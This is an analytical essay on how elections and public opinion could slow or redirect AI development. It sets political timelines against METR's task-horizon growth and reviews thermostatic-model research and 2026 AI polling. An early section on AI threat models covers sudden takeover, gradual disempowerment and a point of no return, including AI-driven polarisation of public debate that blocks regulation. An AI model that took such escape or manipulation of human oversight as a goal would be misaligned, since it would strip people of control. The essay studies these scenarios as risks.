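# Elections and public opinion as slow levers over AI development and deployment

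## How voters can affect AI, and why time matters

Public opinion can affect the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in four steps. People form a view of what AI companies should be doing. Officials respond to that view, or lose office to people who will. The officials write rules, and the developers change what they build, how they test it or whom they sell it to. A *lever* is any way people can slow, redirect or stop the development or use of AI, and the vote is the main lever most adults in a democracy have.

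A change in what the public wants from AI usually takes years to change what developers do, a delay called *latency*. Meanwhile, AI systems keep improving. On the best-known measure of their abilities, the length of the tasks they can complete has grown by a factor of three to eight each year. AI first became a prominent issue in a US national election in the midterms of 3 November 2026. Whether voters can redirect AI policy early enough to matter depends on how long each step between public opinion and developers' behavior takes, and on how much time there is.

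### Four routes from opinion to rules

*Selection* means that voters replace the people in office with others who hold a different position. *Adaptation* means that people in office change their own position to keep their seats. Both can lead to the same law, but selection has to wait for an election, whereas politicians can adapt as soon as they see a bad poll. However, a politician who adapts without facing a vote may change only what they say in speeches.

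Citizens can also bypass their representatives with a *ballot measure*, a proposal that a petition or a public body places on the ballot for voters to decide directly. Many US states allow ballot measures, but the federal government does not. Public opinion can also affect governments that hold no free elections, because they watch for anger that could turn into unrest and sometimes change policy to prevent it. These changes follow no public timetable.

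### What a slow lever is good for

How much the slowness of elections matters depends on the kind of harm people expect from AI. In a sudden takeover, AI systems would seize control within days or weeks, too quickly for Congress to pass a law or for an election to be held. Only public decisions already in force when the takeover began would matter.

In a different scenario, *gradual loss of control*, people lose over many years the ability to correct AI systems, with no single takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Many AI systems and organisations contribute, and none causes the outcome alone. In the pathway the paper sketches, AI does more and more of the work, people can no longer earn a living from theirs, and they lose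 independence along with income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that human influence over society can be lost gradually through incremental progress alone, without a final event or a leap in capability.

A process that takes ten years passes through several elections, and at each one voters could in principle notice what is happening and elect people who will reverse it. This is why elections are worth studying even though they take years to have an effect. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, describes the drift in them as "effectively irreversible". If so, elections early in the process matter much more than later ones.

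The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer undo the loss of control. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, defines it as the day when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. That day may come years before any AI visibly governs anything. He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

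In two of those three, politics fails before engineering does. People still have elections, but the public or the government can no longer use them to influence AI. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years rather than end on a single day, and that it may already be fading.

A point of no return is therefore relative to the lever. Suppose that control becomes unrecoverable at the end of 2032 and that the whole chain from opinion to developers takes three years. Then a change of opinion helps only if it comes before the end of 2029. Someone with the authority to shut down a data centre in an afternoon has almost three years longer. (The dates are invented; nobody knows the real ones.)

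### The political clock

Americans elect the whole House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. Senators serve six years, and about a third of the seats come up every two. A voter who turns against AI may wait up to two years for the next House election. Averaged over every possible starting date, the wait is one year for the House and two for the presidency. A new House majority can hold hearings and block bills, but it cannot enact a law without the Senate and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Changing federal law therefore often has to wait for a presidential election.

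EU voters elect the European Parliament every five years, next in 2029. A new European Commission, which proposes EU laws, takes office after each election. The United Kingdom must hold its next general election by August 2029, though the prime minister can call one sooner.

Voters who win an election still have to wait for policy to change. A new Congress sits in January, two months after the vote. Somebody then has to draft a bill and get it through committees and both chambers. If the law leaves details to an agency, as technical laws generally do, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final version, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later (60 for major rules). Lawsuits then follow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024, and most of its duties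 were set to apply only two years after that. These delays are procedural. Political scientists have separately measured how far policy lags behind public opinion in practice.

### The AI clock

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success as a function of the time a human needs. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which that probability is 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long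 the model works, since models typically finish several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, at about 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the task set and found nearly the same doubling time for the full series, 196 days.

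Recent models have improved faster than that average. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. It attributes this figure to METR's original plot, but the figure fits the newer models better than it fits the 2025 paper. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Both accounts are second-hand, but their numbers are consistent. An increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is a little over five and a half doublings, which works out to one every 3.6 months over the 20 months between the 2025 paper and METR's update of 20 November 2026. This is only a rough check, because the task set changed in between.

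If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting the two clocks side by side gives this:

| Political interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term of the US House | 24 | about 11-fold | 64-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | about 48-fold | about 860-fold |
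| One US presidential term | 48 | about 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| One term of the European Parliament, or the longest UK Parliament | 60 | about 380-fold | 32,768-fold |

If task length starts at one work week, 11-fold growth would bring it to about a quarter of a year by the next House election, and 64-fold growth would bring it to more than a year. Four years at the faster rate would bring it to about eighty years of one person's labour. A "task" of that length probably isn't meaningful, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating exponential growth this far.

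The measurements themselves give firmer reasons for caution. Since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using at the time, so the table extrapolates from a point where the measurements were already unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Estimates below 16 hours were imprecise too. METR (2026) reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

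Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model with a horizon 64 times longer is not 64 times as dangerous, because the danger depends on what the model tries to do, what it can access and who is using it. The horizon also varies between fields by orders of magnitude, and the headline number comes from well-defined tasks that a computer can score. The models did badly when METR gave them tasks that call for judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

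Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that such charts mislead about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about research inside their own companies, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. This is a serious objection to reading the chart as a description of the workplace. It matters less when comparing the pace of AI progress with the election cycle, because that comparison depends on AI's growth rate, not its starting level. Naam notes that a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. At four months each, those would take 28 months, four months longer than a House term.

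His stronger claim is that growth itself has been slow, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026 and at the 80% level. OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the kinds of task stayed comparable, the length of task that agents could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. So the table's seven-month column looks defensible even on messy real work, for people willing to accept frequent failure, while the four-month column is based on benchmarks.

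The pace may also be increasing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research but called that share very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions and defended the redactions,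 saying the details would help others go faster.

Doubling the growth rate squares the growth over a term. If the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half, growth over the two years between House elections would rise from 11-fold to 116-fold. Elections cannot speed up in the same way because the US Constitution fixes their calendar.

### The case for a slow lever

Delay can be useful because a public that has just seen something frightening will support measures it would reject a year later, and a short-lived majority can do lasting harm if it gets its way immediately. The framers of the US Constitution staggered Senate terms partly so that angry voters could not replace the whole chamber in one election. Speed also helps whoever is in power. A government able to impose safety rules on AI developers in a month could repeal them just as quickly, and a short-lived majority might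 want faster AI development.

Waiting can also improve the rules. A legislature that acted in early 2026 on benchmark charts alone would have lacked OpenAI's internal month-by-month data, which the company first published in September. Those data changed the debate about how capable the systems are, so a law passed before then might have addressed the wrong problem.

The case for patience assumes that voters can correct the mistakes of waiting at the next election. They usually can for taxes or housing, but not after a point of no return. The value of patience therefore depends on how near that point is, which nobody knows how to measure. Legislatures can partly solve this problem by taking the time to debate, in advance, a law that lets officials act within days once a defined danger appears. Such a law speeds up the government's response, but voters still have to press for it early.

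## How opinion moves policy, and how long it takes

Legislative calendars and agency deadlines set a minimum delay between a vote and a rule. The real delay is usually longer, because governments tend to meet public demands only partly and in small steps. Political scientists have measured this mainly with public budgets. In the United States, they can compare what Congress did with decades of surveys asking whether the government spends too much or too little.

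### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting, calls for heat while the room is too cold, and stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public behaves in much the same way towards policy. It asks for more when there is too little and stops asking once it gets enough. If the government overshoots, it asks for less. This *thermostatic model* rests on one equation:

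R = P∗ − P

P is the policy in force, for example the size of the defence budget. P∗ is the level the median person prefers, with as many people wanting more than that as wanting less. R, the *relative preference*, is P∗ minus P, so the public wants more when R is positive and less when it is negative. Most surveys ask whether people want more or less than they are getting, which people can answer without having an exact budget in mind.

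Comparing one year with the next gives a second form, in which Δ means "change in":

ΔR = ΔP∗ − ΔP

Demand for more policy can grow because people want more than they did before, or because the government is doing less. A poll showing that more people want "more regulation" doesn't show which of these happened or how much more regulation they want.

Under the model, R should fall if policy increases and nothing else changes, which is a testable prediction. R would stay the same if people paid no attention to what the government did. It would rise if they took their opinions from whoever was in power, because a government that spends more on something usually argues that the country needs it.

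### What the budget data showed

Wlezien tested this on six kinds of US federal spending: defence, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He used the General Social Survey, a national survey that had asked since 1973 whether the country was spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on each. His data ran to 1991, with Roper polls filling two gaps. He calculated net support for each year by subtracting the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little". Comparable budget figures began only in 1976, so his main estimates cover the changes from 1977 to 1991.

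Surveys do not measure P∗ directly, so for defence Wlezien used a stand-in: how many more Americans disliked the Soviet Union than liked it. Controlling for this measure, each 1% real increase in defence appropriations, the money Congress authorises, lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 percentage points. The model explained 84% of the variation in yearly changes. It used only 15 observations, but the estimate barely changed (to 2.5 points) when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

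His equation also contains a constant of 11.5 points a year, the amount net support would have grown if neither the defence budget nor feelings about the Soviet Union had changed. Dividing 11.5 by 2.7 gives 4.3, so the budget had to grow by about 4.3% a year after inflation to keep net support level. For social programmes the equivalent figure was 8.1%. The public's preferred level of spending was itself rising, so a government that met it one year would have fallen behind by the next unless it raised spending again.

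The public responded quickly to defence appropriations. Most of the reaction had already appeared in polls taken in December, just after Congress had made its decision. People responded to the decision itself, and actual spending had no separate effect on their answers. Voters' reaction time therefore doesn't explain why elections are a slow lever over defence.

The reaction was much weaker for social programmes. Except for welfare, spending on a particular programme had no reliable effect on support for spending more on it. People did react to total social spending, but a 1% increase lowered net support by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the effect for defence, and better-educated people reacted more. Wlezien found no reliable reaction for crime, foreign aid or space exploration. His explanation is that people hear a lot about the defence budget and very little about, say, the environment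 budget. The model should therefore hold only where policy is clearly defined and visible, and where the issue has enough *salience*, or weight in people's political choices, for them to follow it.

When the Soviet threat made Americans want more defence spending, they became less keen on social spending, although the reverse did not happen. Public demand for a policy can thus fall because people have become worried about something else.

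### How governments respond

A thermostat is useful only if it is connected to a heater. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, added an equation for the government's side and set out to compare the United States, Britain and Canada. In simplified notation:

ΔP this year = constant + β × R last year + γ × Z last year + error

Z stands for other influences on policy, such as which party is in power, and γ for their strength. If β is above zero, policy moves in the direction the public asked for, whichever party governs. R comes from the previous year because governments settle most of a budget in the year before it takes effect, so even a government that follows the polls closely responds about a year late.

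A positive β is limited evidence of democratic control because, as Soroka and Wlezien acknowledge, politicians and the public may be reacting to the same events rather than to each other. Researchers can't randomly assign public opinion to governments, so they can't fully rule this out. But opinion tends to change before policy does, and there is little sign that future policy predicts present opinion.

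Salience (S) enters this equation too, and in a fuller version β × R becomes β × S × R, where S runs from 0, for an issue nobody cares about, to 1. If S is close to 0, even a large gap between the policy people want and the policy they have moves policy very little. The two halves of the model also depend on each other. Soroka and Wlezien (2009), in *The Thermostatic Model*, point out that if the public did not notice what governments did, politicians would have little reason to do what the public wanted.

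Political institutions affect both how the public responds to policy and how policy responds to public opinion. When national and regional governments share responsibility for a policy, people find it harder to tell what the government is doing. Parliamentary governments can act quickly, but they face fewer checks between elections if they drift away from opinion. In the United States, by contrast, Congress can adjust what a president proposes. Coalition governments have difficulty adjusting to changes in opinion because the agreement the parties make after an election binds them until the next one.

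Even in the US budget data, policy followed opinion only loosely. Public preferences grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. Wlezien notes that a fully responsive government would have quickly closed the gaps between opinion and policy, so these long swings would not have appeared.

### New politicians or changed minds

β measures how strongly policy follows opinion, but not how it happens. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (2013), in *Dynamic Representation*, an article that first appeared in print in 1995, separated selection from adaptation, or "rational anticipation" as they call it.

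"Dynamic Representation" (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) examined two ways that public opinion changes US policy: elections replace officeholders, and officeholders adjust their positions in anticipation of the next election. It treated opinion as a single general preference for more liberal or more conservative policy, and measured policy separately for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. Policy followed opinion in all four institutions. The strength of the response and the balance between the two mechanisms differed, broadly as the Constitution's design would suggest. Supreme Court justices, for instance, are not elected, so opinion cannot influence them through their own elections as it does members of the House.

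The fifty states offer far more cases to study than the federal government does. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used surveys and records of state policy from 1936 to 2014 to estimate how liberal each state's residents and policies were in each year. States with more liberal residents adopted more liberal policies in later years, on economic issues and especially on social ones. The response in any one year was small, but these responses added up to large shifts in policy over many years.

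Changes in which party controlled the state government accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to public opinion. Much of the response apparently came from officials adapting while in office, and it was still gradual even though adaptation is the faster route. Caughey and Warshaw found that states had become more responsive over the decades, but found no reliable sign that direct democracy or limits on campaign money made a difference. Such rules may still matter, because a statewide average over eight decades could easily miss a ballot measure that had a large effect on a single issue.

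Adaptation also depends on politicians knowing what voters think, and they often don't. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that US state politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Officials who misread opinion this way may adapt promptly but in the wrong direction.

### An illustration of the lag

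If policy responds only a little to opinion each year, it can take many years to catch up. Suppose that each year policy closes a share *b* of the gap between what people want and what they have. If what people want doesn't change, the fraction of the gap left after *t* years is (1 − *b*)^*t*. Nobody has estimated *b* for AI, but with an invented value of 0.1, half the gap remains after about 6.6 years, more than three House terms, and a tenth remains after almost 22 years.

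Now suppose the level people want rises by a fixed amount *g* every year. Policy closes a fraction *b* of the gap each year, so the gap grows until *b* times the gap equals *g*, and it settles at *g*/*b*. With *b* = 0.1, the gap is ten years' worth of new demand, so policy stays roughly ten years behind what people want.

The delay does more damage if the wanted level multiplies by a factor *k* each year. Let *s* be policy as a share of the wanted level. Over a year policy closes part of the gap while the target moves, so the new share is (*s* + *b*(1 − *s*))/*k*. Setting this equal to *s* gives the share at which policy settles:

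*s* = *b*/(*k* − 1 + *b*)

| Share of the gap closed each year (*b*) | Time to halve a fixed gap | Policy as a share of the wanted level, if that level grows 5% a year | 20% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 years | 67% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 years | 86% | 60% | 23% |
| 1 | one year | 95% | 83% | 50% |

At the growth rates Wlezien found for spending, a slow government with *b* = 0.1 would still settle at 70% of what people wanted with 4.3% annual growth, and at 55% with 8.1%. Many voters could accept that shortfall, and in budget politics they more or less have. If the level people want doubles every year, the same government settles at 9% of that level.

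As the bottom row shows, a government that closes the whole gap every year still delivers only half of what people want if demand doubles annually, because it is always responding to last year's demand. To deliver more, it would have to act on what people are going to want, for example by passing a law whose requirements tighten automatically as AI systems become more capable.

Demand for AI policy need not grow at the same rate as AI improves. People who see AI systems take on much longer tasks each year might still want one strict rule and no further policy. The model also assumes that policy moves slowly towards the target by a constant share, but real policy sometimes jumps after a disaster.

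### Whose opinion, and does it decide votes?

The discussion so far treats the public as one median person. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page asked whether the US government follows that person's preferences. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the effects of support among middle-income people, support among people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of interest groups.

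The views of middle-income people seemed to predict policy when considered alone, but their effect fell to almost nothing once the model included the affluent and interest groups. A policy change had an estimated chance of adoption of about 18% when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% when four in five did. Newspapers reported the result as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

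The published replies used much of the same data. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical test tended to underestimate middle-income people's influence by a wide margin. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, counted how often each group got its way. The rich and the middle agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, concluded that policy ended up about where it would have been if the government had listened only to the middle. Gilens replied that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it too is a poor substitute for influence.

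He is right about that, but the overlap between income groups' opinions matters more for predicting policy. Those opinions also tend to move together over time, according to the research reviewed in *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025). So the dispute should matter for AI mainly on proposals that divide the affluent from everyone else, such as how to share the profits or who should pay when jobs disappear. Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only around 43% of the time.

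In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels argue that most people know little about policy, choose a party out of group loyalty and then adopt its positions as their own. They also argue that voters punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they say cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach towns. If elections work like this, politicians can learn little from the results about which policies voters want.

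Fowler and Hall (2018) tested the shark example over a much longer period of presidential elections and found little evidence that attacks affected the vote. In the thermostat data, support for more spending fell when governments spent more, which is evidence against the claim that people simply copy their leaders. Grossmann and Wlezien (2024) found that US governing parties lose votes when they push policy too far.

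Policy is only one of many reasons people vote as they do, and most issues carry little weight. Politicians may still adapt to public opinion because they can't be sure which issue will cost them their seat. This depends more on the threat of defeat than on defeat itself, and the threat is weak when politicians believe voters will forget the issue.

### When the thermostat stops working

More recent research suggests the public is less attentive to particular policies than the early defence results indicated. Van Hauwaert and colleagues extended the survey series on education, the environment, health and welfare to 2019. To find out why support for spending in these different areas tends to rise and fall together, they compared the effects of economic growth, spending in each area, total social spending and the president's party.

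People reacted to total social spending. Demand for spending on the environment, for example, fell when the government spent more on social programmes in general. Once the model included this total, spending in a particular area had no reliable effect on demand across the four areas taken together, though there were hints of one for welfare. Demand for education spending did not react reliably to either measure. A growing economy also made people want more social spending.

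When a Democrat was president, net support for more social spending was about three points lower that same year, even after accounting for what the government spent. Wlezien's 1995 study found no such effect, so people seem to have started judging policy by who is president since then. Some of the three-point difference may instead reflect government actions that budgets don't capture, such as regulations.

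In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner (2021) explain changes in opinion mainly by party. On issues where the two parties consistently disagree, people know which party is in charge, assume that policy has moved its way, and lean in the opposite direction, without needing to know what the government has done. This shortcut doesn't work on issues that don't divide the parties. On a few issues, opinion follows long cultural shifts and keeps moving in one direction whoever governs.

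This means the public can adjust its demands to policy with less effort, but also less accurately. A president who does nothing about an issue can still reduce the demand for action, because supporters of action assume that their side is dealing with it.

### AI has no budget line

The defence budget is a single number that Congress sets every year and journalists report. AI policy has no equivalent. It consists of statutes, agency guidance, export controls, court rulings, voluntary promises and companies' own testing rules, and much of it concerns events inside a handful of companies. Someone who wants stricter safety testing can't easily find out whether testing got stricter last year. On Wlezien's range, with defence at one end and space exploration at the other, most AI policy probably belongs near space exploration.

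When people can't see changes in policy, public opinion doesn't respond to them. A government that quietly tightens the rules gets no credit, because demand for tighter rules stays the same, and one that quietly loosens them faces no backlash. Polls may keep showing large majorities for "more regulation" whatever the rules are, and politicians may reasonably conclude that those majorities aren't responding to anything they do.

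The public might stop pressing for AI regulation once a law is signed, since Americans reacted to decisions about defence spending and not to the spending that resulted. Reacting to the decision works tolerably well for a budget, because the money is usually spent. But AI laws often leave the details to agencies and delay the main duties. Public pressure could therefore fade just as companies begin lobbying over the details, well before any developer has to change anything.

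AI policy can also weaken without anyone changing the law. Suppose a statute requires tests designed for the models of 2026. As models become more capable, the same tests catch a smaller share of what could go wrong, so people get less protection than they did when the law passed. In the thermostatic model, P has fallen and R should rise. But a thermostat measures the room's temperature, while voters mostly hear about whether a law exists, so they may not notice that it protects them less.

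Federalism is another source of confusion, because people sometimes want less from one level of government when another has acted. Residents of a state with a strict AI law may feel less need for a federal one, even if the state law covers only some of the harms they worry about.

Even if people don't follow individual AI rules, the evidence on total social spending suggests that they can still respond to a general impression of policy. For AI, that might be an impression of whether the government is keeping technology companies under control. People can also see some results directly, such as a data centre going up nearby or a workplace that has stopped hiring. If the parties took clear, lasting and opposing positions on AI, voters could use the president's party as a rough guide to policy.

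How much these substitutes achieve depends heavily on salience. In the earlier illustration, if a government closes 30% of the gap each year on an issue that voters care about intensely (S = 1), it would close only 10% a year on AI if AI had a third of that weight. The time needed to halve a fixed gap would rise from 1.9 years to 6.6, even though the public wants the same thing in both cases.

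## What the public thinks of AI, and how much it weighs in the vote

Polls about AI can measure *direction*, which side people take (such as stricter or looser rules), or *salience*, how much the issue affects their vote. Large majorities of Americans want AI developed carefully and under stricter rules, but far fewer treat it as a main reason to vote for or against a candidate. A poll showing that 80% want regulation doesn't measure how many of them would vote against their party to get it.

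### How the question changes the number

When polls ask about AI alone, large majorities express worry and support regulation. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In April 2026, 91% of voters supported at least some government regulation, according to *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), a release from Verasight, which ran the survey. Hardly anyone opposes "some" regulation because the phrase covers everything from labeling fake videos to shutting down AI laboratories. A smaller majority, 57%, supported "significant" regulation of AI, just below the share for pharmaceuticals (61%) and well above those for airlines (47%) and social media (28%).

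Other questions appear to measure salience but don't. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They didn't have to choose what the government should put off to make room for it. In September, Quinnipiac University asked about voting more directly. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails. But the question didn't specify the candidate's party, record or views on other issues, such as taxes.

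To measure how much an issue matters to voters, pollsters have to ask about other issues too. The New York Times and Siena University polled 1,503 likely midterm voters in early September, and 61% opposed building AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run their models. Most of these voters cared more about other issues, mainly the economy and foreign policy, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). On election day, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, a figure from NBC News cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

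The exit poll also asked people to pick the country's top issue from a list of six: the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. AI was not an option, so voters who cared about it most had to pick something else.

| Question | Date | Share of voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
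| Do you support at least some government regulation of AI? | April 2026 | 91% | Verasight |
| Is it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation? | May 2026 | 77% | Fox News |
| Would you be more likely to back a candidate who wants stricter guardrails? | September 2026 | nearly 75% | WSHU |
| Are you extremely or very worried about AI? | December 2025 | 63% | Fox News |
| Do you support significant government regulation of AI? | April 2026 | 57% | Verasight |
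| Were data centres crucial to your vote for Congress? | November 2026 | 23% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Which of these six issues is the country's most important? | November 2026 | AI not offered | Scripps News |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

### Opinion from 2023 to 2026

To show whether opinion has changed, the same pollster has to repeat the same question. In Fox News polls, the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose from 56% to 63% in the two years to December 2025. The share who thought AI would change life "a lot" in the next few years also rose, from 43% in 2023 to 53% in March 2026, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. In January 2026, 63% doubted that federal officials could regulate AI properly, a view that Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) describes as largely steady since 2023.

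Opinion changed faster in Quinnipiac's polls. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) compares those from April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to lead to fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 1.4 times as large, or 4.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either change.

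By October 2026, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When asked about its effect on them personally, 50% said AI was good and 49% said it was bad. Many people thus think AI is worse for the country than for themselves, which may be one reason why they hold strong opinions about it but give it only modest weight when they vote.

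Opinion on data centres changed most visibly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans would have welcomed one nearby, a figure that Fortune (2025) presented as low. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to one in their community. By August Gallup had found 71% opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), an opinion piece, and in late September Quinnipiac found close to three-quarters of voters opposed. These polls used different samples and wordings, so the differences between their figures don't reliably measure how much opinion changed. Still, they are consistent with Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which describes a swing from cautious optimism to a largely negative view.

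Opinion also depends on where the data centre would go. The Times and Siena asked about construction "in the U.S.", and 2024 Trump voters supported it by 49% to 47%. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own communities, 55% of Republicans were opposed.

### What the exit poll measured

The AI figures that CBS, CNN and NBC published from the midterms come from one survey, so they aren't independent findings. The research firm SSRS ran it for those networks, ABC, Fox, MS Now and the Associated Press (AP). Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* describes the design. SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews in all fifty states from 22 October, using letters, phone calls, texts and online panels. It added about 25,000 interviews at polling places in 15 states, most of them on election day.

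Verasight (2026) supplied 52,414 of the interviews from its online panel, which would be about half the planned total. Some panel members joined through internet advertising rather than random selection, and SSRS weights the answers to correct for this. A sample this large has very little random error, but its size can't remove bias if, for example, people who take surveys online feel differently about technology from those who don't.

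Among respondents, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. The total, 56%, matches the "over half" in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

Scripps News reports that among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, 62% called corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living, while fewer than 30% said the same of data centres. But only 28% called immigration enforcement crucial, and politicians have never treated immigration as a minor issue. The result for data centres is respectable for a subject that had barely featured in national elections before.

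However, the question was about data centres, not AI as a whole. Someone who is terrified of losing control of AI but doesn't object to data centres could truthfully have called them a minor factor. The 23% is therefore a poor measure of how many people voted on AI safety.

The published figures also conflict on how many voters think AI will mostly harm society. An early report of the exit poll put the share at 57%, while NDTV Profit attributes "two-thirds" to the NBC version. Finalised data for Democratic House voters help to choose between them, since 65% of that group expected mostly harm. If Democrats won 50% to 55% of the vote, an overall share of two-thirds would mean that about 68% of the remaining voters expected mostly harm, a higher share than among Democrats. An overall share of 57% would put the remaining voters at 47% to 49%.

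The second result is far more plausible. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 47% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats thought AI was bad for society, so 57% is probably about right for all voters. The "two-thirds" figure may be the Democratic result mislabeled, although differences in wording or early weighting could also explain the discrepancy.

### Why a "crucial" issue may not change a vote

Suppose a voter compares two candidates, A and B. Their overall preference for A can be written as:

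V = L + S × D

Suppose a voter is choosing between candidates A and B, and let V = L + S × D. L is how much the voter prefers A on everything except AI, D is how much better they think A would handle AI, and S is how much AI matters to them. They vote for A if V is positive and for B if it is negative. AI changes the vote only when S × D has the opposite sign from L and is larger in magnitude. A voter who cares a lot about AI can still vote as they would have anyway, because their other preferences are too strong or because they see little difference between the candidates on AI.

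In 2026, CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. Voters' preference for one party over the other on AI was also often slight. Roughly half of Democratic House voters didn't think either party could handle AI better. In April, voters preferred the Democrats on AI by only 51% to 46%, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, and in September the Times and Siena found the Republicans ahead on data centres, 42% to 40%.

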